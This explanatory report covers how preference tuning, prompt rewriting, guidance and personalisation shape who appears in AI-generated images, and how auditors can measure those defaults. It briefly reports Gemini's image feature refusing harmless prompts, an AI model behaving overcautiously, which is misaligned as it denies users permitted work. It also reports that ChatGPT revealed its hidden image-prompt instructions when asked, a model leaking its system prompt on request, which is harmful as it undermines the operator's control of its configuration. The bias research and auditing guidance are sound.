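The size of the change in attractiveness on PixArt-α reflects how strongly the method optimised the reward. The average reward rose by about seven of its original standard deviations on PixArt-α, but only about two on SDXL-Turbo, where attractiveness changed much less.

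Without any such push, the link is modest. Mannering and colleagues generated 50,000 faces with five models, using prompts that described features such as age, smile and glasses. The correlation between predicted attractiveness and reward ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, depending on the generator and the reward model. If both quantities roughly follow bell curves, the tuned-distribution formula gives a simple rule:

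shift in attractiveness = correlation × shift in reward

Tuning that raised the reward by two standard deviations would raise attractiveness by between 0.14 and 0.7 standard deviations. Few users would notice a rise of 0.14, but a rise of 0.7 would make more than three-quarters of the tuned faces more attractive than the average face before tuning. The choice of reward model and the strength of the tuning may therefore explain some of the large differences in how attractive commercial generators' faces are, though the companies that make them don't publish enough detail to check.

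### Sexualised women and a drift towards white faces

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also used ReNO, with three generators and several reward models. Like the test with "unattractive face", its experiment shows how raising the score changes a picture, but it doesn't measure what a generator does after ordinary preference tuning.

Some of their prompts named a race and a sex but nothing sexual, as in "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as not safe for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The amount of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The researchers counted everything above "neutral" on the classifier's four-level scale, so the flagged pictures range from mildly suggestive to explicit.

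To test the effect on race, they needed neutral prompts that still started with varied people. They searched for starting noise that would produce, say, an Asian female doctor from the words "a photo of a doctor", then optimised that noise for reward. With HPS, 89% of the pictures that began with a non-White person ended with one whom their software classified as White, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Pictures that began with a White person overwhelmingly stayed that way.

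The noise behind the non-White doctors may instead have been unusual, so that almost any disturbance would return the generator to its default. This could explain part of the drift, including some of the 36% with CLIP, which isn't trained on human preferences. It doesn't easily explain why HPS caused so much more drift, or why non-White people kept their race more often when the researchers lowered the reward instead of raising it.

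Whether pictures shifted toward men or women depended on the reward model. ImageReward turned more than 39% of the pictures of women into pictures of men, whereas Mannering and colleagues found that faces became more female with HPSv2.1 and PickScore. The studies also used different prompts, one asking for occupations and the other for faces. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that reward scores for occupations tend to follow American employment figures, with men scoring higher in jobs held mostly by men.

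They also scored existing sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in race and sex. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the caption was a negative word such as "dishonest". *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* found tiny effects, but it changed only the lightness of people's skin. The matched pictures also differ in facial features and sometimes in small details such as earrings, so the two results don't contradict each other.

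### The same model before and after tuning

Guo and colleagues attribute demographic bias mainly to the pretraining data and aesthetic bias to preference tuning, but they state this in passing and don't test it. The best test is to tune one generator with several reward models and count who appears in its images before and after.

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied a video generator in *From Preferences to Prejudice*. Their prompts described a person doing one of 42 everyday activities, such as baking or reading. Some prompts used only the words "a person", and others specified an ethnicity but not a sex. Three image-reading models labelled the people in the videos, and their labels agreed well with human checks.

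| Version of the video generator | Men, when the prompt named an ethnicity | White people, when it said only "a person" |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90% | 89% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 96% | 87% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 61% | 93% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 69% | 88% |

The percentages are converted from the study's published scores. For ethnicity, each score is the difference between a group's share and an equal share. These scores add up to zero only if the equal share is based on the number of groups that appeared in each version's videos, which ranged from two to five. Cai and colleagues interpret the lower score for White people after tuning with HPSv2.1 as an improvement in balance. Under this conversion, the share of White people rose slightly, and their score fell because fewer groups appeared, which raised the equal share.

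The division therefore holds for ethnicity in this experiment but not for sex. The people the generator depicted were overwhelmingly White before tuning and remained so afterwards, as the formula predicts for a model that rarely produced anyone else. The share of men changed by up to 29 percentage points. It rose with HPSv2.0, which scored pictures of men higher than pictures of women, and fell with HPSv2.1 and PickScore, which scored pictures of women slightly higher.

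The strength of a reward model's preference poorly predicted the size of the change. HPSv2.0's preference for men was about six times as strong as HPSv2.1's preference for women, yet HPSv2.1 changed the odds more. Combining rewards can also reverse the result. Another video generator, T2V-Turbo, was tuned with HPSv2.1 and two models that judge how well a video matches its text. Its share of men was 92%, compared with 88% in the untuned original.

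A shift of this size could help explain why Google's image model defaults almost entirely to women. Tuning with HPSv2.1 multiplied the odds that an image showed a woman by nearly six. If a model started with 60% women, roughly their share among LAION's faces in their twenties, the same increase in odds would raise that share to 90%. This calculation is not evidence of how Google trained its model, and other generators that have gone through preference tuning default mostly to men.

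The second half of the claim has better support. Guo and colleagues compared FLUX.1 dev with DanceFlux, a version tuned further with HPSv2.1 and CLIP, on 30 prompts that asked for a happy, sad, fearful or angry person. A separate model scored how well each face showed the requested emotion. DanceFlux scored higher than the original on happiness (0.61 against 0.50) but much lower on anger (0.27 against 0.51). FLUX.1 Krea, which Krea's team tuned to its own taste, scored 0.65 on anger. Preference tuning can therefore make faces more cheerful than the user wants, but the effect depends on whose preferences the developer uses.

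Rewarding good looks is an aesthetic preference, but it also changes the demographics of the images when reward models score young women highest. In tests by Mannering and colleagues, for example, faces became younger and more female. Pretraining probably largely determines which ethnic groups a generator can readily show, while tuning can substantially change the mix of ages and sexes. The evidence for this comes from older or smaller models, because the companies behind the leading products rarely release the untuned versions needed for a direct comparison.

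### Correcting the scores

Changing the question can weaken the bias. In the study by Mannering and colleagues, asking about fidelity reduced the preference for attractive faces but did not remove it. ImageReward's raters wrote descriptions and gave separate ratings for quality before they ranked the pictures, which may be why its scores follow attractiveness least. People who took longer over the survey also showed less bias, but the difference was not significant.

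For reward models that already exist, Mannering and colleagues propose adjusting the score:

corrected score = S + b₀ × A + b₁

S is the original score, A is the face's predicted attractiveness, and b₀ and b₁ are two numbers fitted on 1,000 pictures. If better-looking faces score too high, b₀ is negative. The fitting procedure minimises:

‖S − corrected score‖² + λ × I(A; corrected score)

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. In the second, I is the *mutual information*, which is zero when a face's attractiveness tells us nothing about its score. λ sets the balance between the two aims. On the remaining pictures, the correlations fell from between 0.07 and 0.35 to between −0.01 and 0.11. For example, the correlation for HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

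The correction requires few resources, but it depends on a program that predicts attractiveness, whose predictions reflect the taste of the people who labelled its training photographs. The correction is meant only for prompts that don't mention looks, so somebody who asks for a beautiful face should still get one. The test covered only the scores of finished pictures, so it is still unknown how much the faces would change if a developer tuned a generator with the corrected scores.

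Cai and colleagues intervened more forcefully. They trained a reward model on 2.94 million pairs of pictures that always ranked the woman above the man, then used it to tune the same video generator. The share of men fell from 90% to 65%. A reward model trained on the opposite ranking raised it to 98%. They deliberately didn't build a neutral reward model, because the generator already favoured men. By the tuned-distribution formula, reducing the share of men from 90% to 50% would take an extra reward for women of about 2.2β. The same method could in principle favour older or plainer faces, but the developer would have to choose a target and stop tuning when the generator reached it.

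### Rewards designed for portraits

Some developers treat the preference for attractive faces as a goal rather than an error to correct. Xu and colleagues tuned Qwen-Image-2.0 with separate rewards for following the prompt, general aesthetics and portraits. They considered general aesthetic scores insufficient for pictures of people, "where facial attractiveness and anatomical correctness are critical". Annotators scored portraits for facial attractiveness and for realistic skin and hair, to capture "the standards of human beauty".

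Annotators gave each picture an absolute score, and the reward model learned to predict it on a scale from 1 to 5. Xu and colleagues found that this produced better pictures than training on paired choices. Absolute scoring also makes the preference for attractive faces explicit, since a picture can lose points because the person in it isn't good-looking enough. The same reward also penalises faults such as extra fingers and distorted features, so a developer who removed it would lose those corrections too. It would be better to score anatomy and texture without asking about beauty.

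In *PortraitGen*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) aim for realism instead. They use two rewards to counter the oversaturated colours and oily-looking skin that they say current tuning produces. For the first, professional annotators scored more than 90,000 portraits for content, clarity, composition, and light and colour. For the second, the team paired about 10,000 real photographs with AI-made versions of the same scenes and trained a model to identify which looked more artificial, which it did correctly about 96% of the time. During tuning, they also include a real photograph in each group of generated pictures, so that the generator learns from something it didn't make.

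More realistic skin doesn't necessarily mean more ordinary-looking people. The portraits behind the first reward came mainly from celebrity street photography and magazines, which the team chose "to ensure a high aesthetic baseline". None of the reward's four categories measures beauty, but nearly everyone in the pictures may already be good-looking. A generator tuned this way could learn to add pores and stray hairs while still producing attractive faces.

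## How prompt rewriting and sampling settings change the default

A company can change a default after training by altering the text the image model receives or the settings it runs with. Both cost far less than retraining. OpenAI has described how ChatGPT processed image prompts in 2023, from start to finish.

### One vague prompt in ChatGPT

Suppose a user typed "a portrait of a veterinarian" into ChatGPT in October 2023. GPT-4, the language model that ran the chat, first wrote a longer prompt, because OpenAI had tuned it to fill vague requests with "interesting details". The new prompt might describe an examination room, a nervous dog, the light from a window, and the vet's sex and ancestry. The image model, DALL·E 3, then drew an image from this prompt. OpenAI called this *grounding* the prompt. DALL·E 3 followed detailed text closely, so any detail GPT-4 wrote no longer depended on the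 image model's own default, which leaned towards young white women.

The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reprints what appear to be GPT-4's instructions. OpenAI hadn't confirmed them, but ChatGPT gave the same text to different accounts when asked. GPT-4 had to write four descriptions unless the user wanted another number, make them as diverse as possible, and state each person's descent and gender "using direct terms". It could not give everyone in the same occupation the same gender or race. The instructions don't require a range of ages, builds or looks, so GPT-4 could have followed every rule and still described four 28-year-old vets.

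OpenAI compared six versions of the rewriting step. The scores measure how accurately each version carried out the behaviour OpenAI wanted, such as adding gender and race where a prompt lacked them. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

| Instructions to GPT-4 | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
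| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0. Better instructions had gained 3.2 points, and a second rewrite would have gained up to 13.1 more. OpenAI left out the second rewrite because of the added complexity, the user's experience and the delay, since every user would have had to wait for another language model before image generation could begin. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, found that on a university's computers a language model took about 20 seconds to rewrite a prompt, longer than the 14 seconds the image model took to generate four pictures.

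OpenAI also reported that early versions changed details users had specified, added people to scenes and gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. Rewriting could also alter a prompt's meaning, introduce biases or go against what the user wanted. Even a correct description of one person could change how another looked. One test prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist, without specifying her ancestry. When the prompt called the man Asian, the woman came out looking Asian too. The same didn't happen when it called him African.

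*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a developer's complaint from January 2024 about a request for a child named Kate cooking with friends. The rewritten prompt made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. The article also describes instructions, extracted in December 2023, that assigned ancestries with "EQUAL probability", a rule that was gone a month later.

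### The Gemini episode

In February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated pictures of people, and withdrew it within three weeks. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. The company had also tuned it to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog probably don't want to see only one ethnicity.

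The second kind of tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". A prompt for someone walking a dog could show anybody, but a prompt about a particular time and place narrows who belongs in the picture. Peinl mentions two results that spread on social media: black German soldiers in the Second World War and Asian founding fathers of the United States. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people but left the rest of the image feature running.

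Raghavan didn't explain whether the tuning changed the prompts, the image model or both, so the episode is only weak evidence about prompt rewriting. Peinl tested rewriting directly by having four language models diversify prompts such as "king of England" and "Viking". The rewrites were mostly historically accurate, but Mistral's model specified women for three of its four pictures of the king, and ChatGPT specified a female pope, though Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a black pope instead. The test included only five historical prompts, too few to show how often such mistakes happen. It does suggest that a language model can usually recognise when showing a range of people would be wrong, which a fixed rule applied to every prompt can't do.

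### Who can see the rewriting now

Several services still rewrite prompts automatically. In the image tool that OpenAI offers to developers, a language model revises each prompt and returns the new version with the picture. The documentation lists no option to turn this off. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf, and the model adds a sentence that makes both animals "cute and friendly" and the style "warm, heartwarming". The user asked for neither, so the rewriting has set an aesthetic default.

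Developers can also send a prompt straight to OpenAI's image models. Even then, a setting called "complexity", which defaults to high, controls how much the model plans before it draws. OpenAI warns that high complexity can introduce unwanted changes.

Other companies have offered different amounts of control over rewriting. Microsoft, which sold access to DALL·E 3 until March 2026, let customers read the revised prompt but not disable the revision, according to its *Prompt transformation*. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a rewriter for Google's Imagen models that is on by default but can be turned off. Google returns the rewritten prompt only when the original has fewer than 30 words, so people who write long, careful prompts can't check what it changed. At xAI, a language model writes the image prompt, but developers who want to use their own exact wording can bypass it.

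In some newer products, the language model does more than lengthen the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before producing the picture. Google Cloud advertises that its Nano Banana models also reason about a prompt first. A revised prompt, where the user can see one, may therefore record only some of the choices behind the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* explains how the company blocks harmful pictures but doesn't cover prompt rewriting or which people appear by default, so the 2023 card remains the fuller account of both.

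Hidden rewriting does the most harm when users know exactly what they want. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), 1,893 people each tried at least ten times to reproduce a target picture using DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3, or DALL·E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting their prompts. The rewriting erased 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 in how closely the images matched the target. The true loss may be larger, because the researchers couldn't fully turn off rewriting in the group meant to have none. The targets were marketing pictures, graphic designs and photographs of buildings. Copying a specific picture is the opposite of making a vague request, where added details can help most.

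### Training a rewriter for variety

Lee and colleagues at Krea built a language model, called a prompt expander, that turns short requests into the kind of long caption Krea 2 was trained on. For each of a set of long captions, they had another model write the short, conversational prompt a user might have typed. The expander learned to turn these prompts back into the long captions. They also gave it extra examples of artistic pictures, and a slight lean towards photography for prompts that call for a photo.

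In the second stage, the team scored the expander on the pictures its prompts produced. They rewarded picture quality and people's preferences, and separately checked whether the longer prompt was still faithful to the request. These rewards created a risk that the expander would settle on one safe style that always scored well. To prevent this, the team generated a group of pictures for each prompt, used a vision network called DINOv3 to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and gave a higher reward when the lists differed more. When they tried phasing this reward out, the pictures quickly became more alike, so they kept it throughout.

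A developer therefore has to keep rewarding variety, because the other rewards work against it. The variety reward counts any visual difference, so pictures in varied styles could score well even if they all showed the same kind of young woman. If the preference rewards score good-looking people higher, as many reward models do, the expander could learn to add youth and beauty to the prompt. Lee and colleagues don't report who appears in the pictures, so both possibilities are untested.

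### Guidance

Of the sampling settings, the most important for variety is *classifier-free guidance*, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed in 2021. During training, developers hide the caption from some of the pictures, so that the network learns to work both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation, the program computes both directions of change and exaggerates the difference:

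guided direction = u(no prompt) + w × [u(prompt) − u(no prompt)]

With w = 1, this is the ordinary direction for the prompt. Developers usually choose a higher value because the pictures then match the prompt better and look cleaner. In an idealised version, the pictures follow this distribution:

p_guided(picture) ∝ p(picture | prompt)^w × p(picture)^(1 − w)

Real samplers follow it only roughly, but it shows why variety shrinks. Suppose a model draws women in 80% of its nurse pictures, and in half of the pictures of people it makes without a prompt. The nurses' ages average 35, with a standard deviation of 10 years, while the ages without a prompt average 40, with a standard deviation of 20. Treating age as a bell curve unrelated to sex gives:

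| Guidance, w | Women | Average age | Standard deviation of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 35.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 94% | 34.3 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 33.8 | 5.5 |

At w = 4, almost no male nurses remain and the range of ages has nearly halved, although the network hasn't changed. But guidance exaggerates only what the prompt changes. If 80% of the people drawn without a prompt were also women, the share would stay at 80% at any w. Guidance can therefore turn a mild stereotype about a job into a near-certainty, but it explains less well why the prompt "a person" produces young people.

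Turning guidance down doesn't always restore the variety. Lee and colleagues ran the last stage of Krea 2's preference tuning without guidance and found that the unguided pictures soon came to resemble guided ones. An optional further stage trains the model to imitate its own guided output. Part of the effect of guidance is then in the network itself, and users can't remove that part by changing the setting.

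### Negative prompts and fast models

A *negative prompt* lists what the picture should not contain. The program uses it in place of "no prompt" in the formula, so each step moves away from pictures that fit the negative prompt. Users often write "ugly", hoping to avoid twisted hands and muddy colours, but people also apply that word to faces. As an invented example, suppose half of the nurses a model draws are good-looking, compared with a fifth of the people it draws for "ugly". Under the idealised formula, using "ugly" as the negative prompt would make 80% of the nurses good-looking at w = 2 and 98% at w = 4. If the negative prompt were empty and half the people in unprompted pictures were good-looking, the share would stay at half. This suggests that naming the actual fault, such as "extra fingers", is better than writing "ugly".

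Few-step models may also lose variety. They come from *distillation*, in which a fast model is trained to produce in a few steps what a slower one produces in dozens. In Peinl's tests, a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 made four pictures in 2.6 seconds, while FLUX.1 dev took 50 steps and 38 seconds.

Many distillation methods, including the family that Krea's belongs to, minimise the KL divergence of the fast model from the slow one. If the slow model draws 90% women and 10% men, a fast model that draws only women has a divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, while one that draws only men has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. A perfect copy would have a divergence of zero, so the method isn't designed to leave anyone out, but when the copy is imperfect, leaving out the minority adds less divergence than leaving out the majority.

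### Personal defaults

Midjourney lets users replace part of the shared default with their own. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, the company said its software had been filling the gaps in prompts with the combined preferences and biases of its community. With personalisation, it uses the individual user's taste instead.

Midjourney's *Personalization* explains that, in an earlier version, users choose between pairs of pictures on the website, then add "--p" to a prompt to apply the preferences the system has learned. They can also apply another person's preferences by adding that person's code. Midjourney later reduced the number of ratings needed to 40 and expected a user's preference profile to be fairly stable by 200. Users can make a profile their permanent default or build one from pictures they upload. When version 8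 came out, Midjourney told users that it was still working on the standard look and urged them to turn personalisation up high. It recommended a "--raw" setting for plainer pictures.

If both pictures in a pair show a handsome 25-year-old, ranking them can't record a user's wish for someone older or plainer. Uploading pictures avoids this problem, but the user has to notice what is missing and find pictures of it.

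Sharon (2026), in *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users*, describes how Google's Gemini can, with permission, use a person's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and search activity to turn a short prompt into a picture that suits that person's life. The default can therefore differ between two people who type the same prompt.

### Which defaults move easily

Rewriting prompts can make the people in generated images more varied in sex and skin tone. Peinl ran 14 job prompts through the four-step Stable Diffusion 3.5, making four pictures for each. With the original wording, 12 of the 14 prompts produced only men or only women. None did after Anthropic's Claude rewrote them, but seven still did after Meta's Llama rewrote them. The share of people who weren't white rose from 25% to between 48% and 57%, depending on the language model. So even a few-step model could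 produce images of people it rarely showed by default.

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose what share of the pictures each group should get. Their software writes a separate prompt for each group, so if the target is one-third dark skin, a third of the prompts ask for dark skin. In tests on four older image models, skin tones moved in the intended direction. The method needs a batch of pictures to meet such a quota, so it can't do so for someone who asks for only one.

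The wording has to describe something visible. Peinl found that weaker language models used the phrase "diverse representation", which a picture of one person can't show. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* gives a similar example, in which "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings". In that study's tests of Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5, rewriting users' prompts barely changed the bias scores, and a fixed instruction to be fair made them slightly worse.

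FairPro, a method the same researchers designed for image models that use a language model to read the prompt, worked better. The language model first works out which stereotypes the prompt might trigger, then writes itself a new hidden instruction for reading that prompt. The scores in the table run from 0, when all groups appear equally often, to 1.

| Attribute | Qwen-Image, usual instruction | Qwen-Image, FairPro | SANA 1.5, usual instruction | SANA 1.5, FairPro |
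|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.925 | 0.816 | 0.906 | 0.771 |
| Ethnicity | 0.826 | 0.741 | 0.828 | 0.709 |
| Appearance | 0.878 | 0.859 | 0.823 | 0.745 |
| Age | 0.978 | 0.958 | 0.946 | 0.933 |

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* found that gender and ethnicity improved most and age barely changed, but all four attributes remained strongly skewed. Peinl's results for age are mixed. Old people became more common with all four language models, rising from 7% to as much as 19%, but young people also became more common with three of them. Middle-aged people became rarer. Each percentage is based on only about 60 people.

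A default can survive prompt rewriting when the language model never mentions the attribute. In Peinl's study, the language models' rewrites didn't account for "an emotional person" coming out mostly female, so they varied age and ethnicity more than sex. Better instructions to the language model can easily fix that, but they can't fix an image model that doesn't follow the rewritten prompt. When the rewritten prompts asked for a "curvy" model on a catwalk, FLUX drew women who still looked fit, though less thin than the others. It did respond to "plus-sized". For a ballet dancer with a prosthetic leg, FLUX did fairly well, Stable Diffusion 3.5 left out the other leg, and the older SDXL drew two healthy legs. SDXL also tended to put the patient in the wheelchair when the prompt put the doctor there.

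Sex and skin tone are therefore the easiest defaults to change at this stage, while some defaults for body type and disability persist because the image model doesn't reliably draw the alternatives. FairPro's weak effect on age could come from either the language model or the image model, since FairPro changes how the language model reads the prompt without producing a new text to inspect. Prompting for "a 60-year-old nurse" and counting how often a 60-year-old appears would show which model is responsible.

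## How defaults can be measured and disclosed

To describe a model's default for age in pictures of nurses, for example, an auditor needs to measure how old the nurses look when the prompt doesn't mention age, and how often the model shows a 60-year-old when the prompt asks for one. The choice of prompts, settings and labelling software can change either result considerably, so a published default means little without a description of the method.

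### Making the pictures

The prompts should leave out the attribute under study. An audit should use several, because a small change of wording in Balestri's audit reversed the sex one model depicted by default. It is safest to finalize the list of prompts before seeing any pictures and to report the results for each wording separately.

For GRADE, Rassin and colleagues wrote six prompts for each object. Three put it in a familiar scene, such as a cookie during Christmas festivities, and three in an unlikely one, such as a cookie in a volcano crater. The Christmas scene may explain tree-shaped cookies, but if the cookies are round in both scenes, the model probably associates that shape with cookies in general. An audit of how a model depicts nurses could likewise place some in a hospital corridor and others on a fishing boat.

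The auditor fixes and records the model version, the date, the picture size, the number of steps, the guidance and any negative prompt. For a commercial app, the auditor also uses a fresh account with personalisation turned off. If the app lets users turn off prompt rewriting, the auditor can run the whole batch with and without it to separate the rewriter's default from the image model's. Every picture should start from new random noise, and the auditor should keep refusals and failures in the record.

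The number of pictures an audit needs depends on the question. With 200 pictures, the margin of error on a share is at most about 7 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 3. An auditor needs 299 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one member of a group that makes up 1% of the output. Spreading the pictures over many prompts gives a broader result, but a less precise one than the same number of independent pictures would give, because pictures from the same prompt resemble one another. If each of ten prompts always produced people of a single age, 200 pictures would give no more information about age than ten pictures, one from each prompt.

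### A worked example

Suppose an auditor makes 200 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a nurse on a break", and age-estimation software classifies 148 of the nurses as under 35.

share = pictures with the attribute / all pictures = 148 / 200 = 74%

Another 200 pictures would give a slightly different count. The 95% interval for the model's true share runs from about 67% to 80%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true share in about 95 of 100 such audits.

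The software also makes mistakes. Say it recognises 90% of the nurses who look under 35, which is its *sensitivity*, and correctly classifies 85% of the others, which is its *specificity*. The auditor can then correct the share:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.74 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1), or about 79%. The share goes up because the software missed about 16 young nurses and wrongly counted only about 6 older ones as young. The interval also widens, to between 70% and 86%. If the auditor estimated the two error rates from only 100 hand-checked pictures in each age group, a fairer interval would be 68% to 89%.

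A share describes one value of an attribute. Entropy describes how evenly the pictures are spread over all k values:

normalised entropy = −Σ share × log(share) / log k

Normalized entropy equals 1 when all values are equally common and 0 when only one appears. It is one minus the concentration score that Kolli and colleagues used. The nurses in the invented example score 0.75, but a model that made 79% of its nurses older than 35 would get the same score. Entropy should therefore always be reported with the shares used to calculate it.

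To compare the default with a reference distribution, the auditor can use the *total variation distance*:

distance = ½ × Σ |share − reference share|

Total variation distance is the fraction of a model's pictures that would have to change for their distribution to match a reference. Take a model that shows 79% of nurses as under 35. If 30% of a country's nurses were under 35, the distance would be 0.49, so about half the pictures would need a nurse from the other age group. The distance from an equal split between the two age groups is 0.29. The choice of reference is a value judgement that the auditor has to state. KL divergence is a common alternative, but it is harder to interpret and becomes infinite if the model produces a group that the reference lacks.

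Finally, the auditor measures the override rate. For "a photo of a 60-year-old nurse on a break", the auditor might decide in advance to accept anyone who looks between 50 and 70. If 61 of 100 pictures qualify, the override rate is 61%. Refusals count as failures because the user didn't receive the requested picture.

### Who labels the pictures

A generated nurse has no actual age, so "correct" in the worked example can only mean that the software's estimate matches people's judgments of how old she looks. Every automatic method therefore depends on a human panel at some point. Panels are slow and expensive, and their members disagree, but an auditor can at least report the disagreement.

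Specialised classifiers take little compute and always give the same image the same label. But they cover only a few categories and can be inaccurate on some of them. The age classifiers in the audits of LAION and of open models put only about 60% to 73% of real photographs in the right age band.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, are much more flexible. Rassin and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their pictures and checked 1,000 of its answers, which matched the majority vote of three crowd workers 90.2% of the time. Labelling 100 pictures from one prompt cost about $0.12.

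In a further check on cake shapes, agreement was 88% for pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 91.2% for FLUX.1-dev and 99.5% for SDXL-Turbo. An error rate measured on photographs or on one generator's pictures may therefore be wrong for a different generator. Xu's tests, in which aesthetic scores behaved differently on synthetic and real faces, also suggest this. An auditor should have people check a random sample from each generator and use the resulting error rates in the correction.

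The wording of the question also affects the score. Teotia and colleagues found that when they asked whether a picture showed "a metal dining table in a living room", the living room affected the score for metal, so they shortened the question to "a metal dining table". If a judge is asked about "a female nurse on a hospital ward", the ward might similarly raise the score, so it is better to ask only about the person's sex.

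Rassin and colleagues excluded pictures that GPT-4o couldn't match to any listed answer. There were 115 of these among the 1,000 checked pictures, and in 92 of them the generator had failed to draw the object at all. Excluding failures is reasonable when measuring a default, provided the auditor reports how many there were. If a model failed more often on old faces than on young ones, excluding the failures would make its default look younger.

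Skin and clothing are better measured than categorized, though measurement has problems too. Abdel Magid and colleagues measured the share of the visible person, including hair and clothes, that was bare skin below the face. This picks up a lower neckline that a yes-or-no detector for sexual content would miss. The researchers decided against using skin tone as a stand-in for race because, as Xu recounts, the estimates changed too much with lighting and shading.

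### Why attractiveness is harder

People mostly agree on whether a nurse looks nearer 25 or 60, but they agree less on whether she is attractive, which is purely a matter of opinion. A classifier with "90% accuracy" for attractiveness matches, 90% of the time, the taste of the people who labelled its training pictures. The correction for sensitivity and specificity still works, but the corrected figure estimates how many pictures that group would find attractive.

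Studies that report attractiveness can measure different things. CelebA-HQ has a yes-or-no label, Mannering and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100, and Alvero and colleagues asked Americans for ratings from 1 to 7. Nobody can convert one of these measures into another, and none of them shows how attractive the faces would seem to people in Lagos or to people over 70.

A useful report would give the number of raters, their ages, sexes and countries, how the auditor recruited them, and the exact question they answered. Raters should see photographs of real people in the same session, as in Alvero and colleagues' study, because "1.6 points above photographs of real nurses" is easier to interpret than "4.9 out of 7". Where groups of raters disagree, the auditor should publish each group's average.

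Reward models are a poor substitute for such a panel. Mannering and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, for an attractive face and the much newer GPT Image 2 for an unattractive version of it. All four reward models they tried scored the older model's picture higher, despite its visible flaws. An auditor who used one of these scores to check that two sets of pictures were equally well made would again be partly measuring how attractive the faces were.

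Asking people about realism has a similar problem. Mannering and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants briefly saw photographs of real faces and guessed which were AI-made. The more attractive a face was, the more real it seemed to them. Separate groups of raters should therefore judge attractiveness and realism.

### GRADE and DIMCIM

GRADE automates most of this procedure for everyday objects. A language model writes the prompts, lists relevant attributes and their possible values, and sorts GPT-4o's answers about the images into those values. The score is the normalised entropy of those values. Averaged over 100 objects, no model scored above 0.64, and FLUX.1-dev scored 0.47. For "a princess at a children's party", FLUX.1-dev scored 0.22, because the princess was always white and wore a dress and tiara. Larger models tended to score lower (correlation −0.7 across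 the 12 models).

Rassin and colleagues call the score "reference-free", meaning that it needs no comparison set of pictures. But its implicit reference is an equal share for each value the language model listed. A model that draws open and closed umbrellas equally often scores 1 if those are the only values listed. If the list also includes "half-open", the same pictures score 0.63. Scores are comparable between models scored with the same lists, but a score of 0.5 for one attribute and 0.7 for another may reflect differences between the lists.

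Another version of the measure uses total variation distance from LAION's pictures. Its results barely correlated (0 to 0.12) with those of Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure that compares generated and real pictures through a neural network's summary of them. A developer who reports only the standard measure has therefore disclosed very little about defaults.

DIMCIM adds the override test. Teotia and colleagues use a model that gives each picture a probability of showing an attribute, then calculate:

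score for an attribute = its average probability − the average probability of the alternatives

Suppose pictures of "a table in a living room" average 0.9 for wood, 0.2 for metal and 0.1 for glass. Each material's score is its own average minus the mean of the other two, so wood scores 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, metal −0.30 and glass −0.45. The Does-it score is one minus the average size of these scores, ignoring their signs, which here gives 0.5. The Can-it score uses prompts that ask for each material in turn and is the average of the requested materials' scores. The benchmark has 30 kinds of object, 930 neutral prompts and 14,641 prompts that name an attribute.

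They removed captions about people because they didn't want to take a position on how a model should portray people. The method would also work for nurses and ages, and the newer IMPLICIT-Bench does something similar for stereotypes of people.

### OpenAI's figures from 2025

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-4o's built-in image generator, has the fullest set of numbers from a leading company. OpenAI ran prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor" 20 times each and labelled the results automatically. The table shows its figures for pictures of individuals.

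| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced both sexes | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Prompts that produced more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% |

The newer model was more varied on every measure, but 54% of prompts still produced the same sex in all 20 pictures. The last three rows depend heavily on the number of pictures per prompt. If 5% of a model's doctors are women, 20 pictures have a 64% chance of including at least one woman, and 100 pictures have a 99% chance. Anyone who repeats the test also has to use 20 pictures per prompt to get comparable results.

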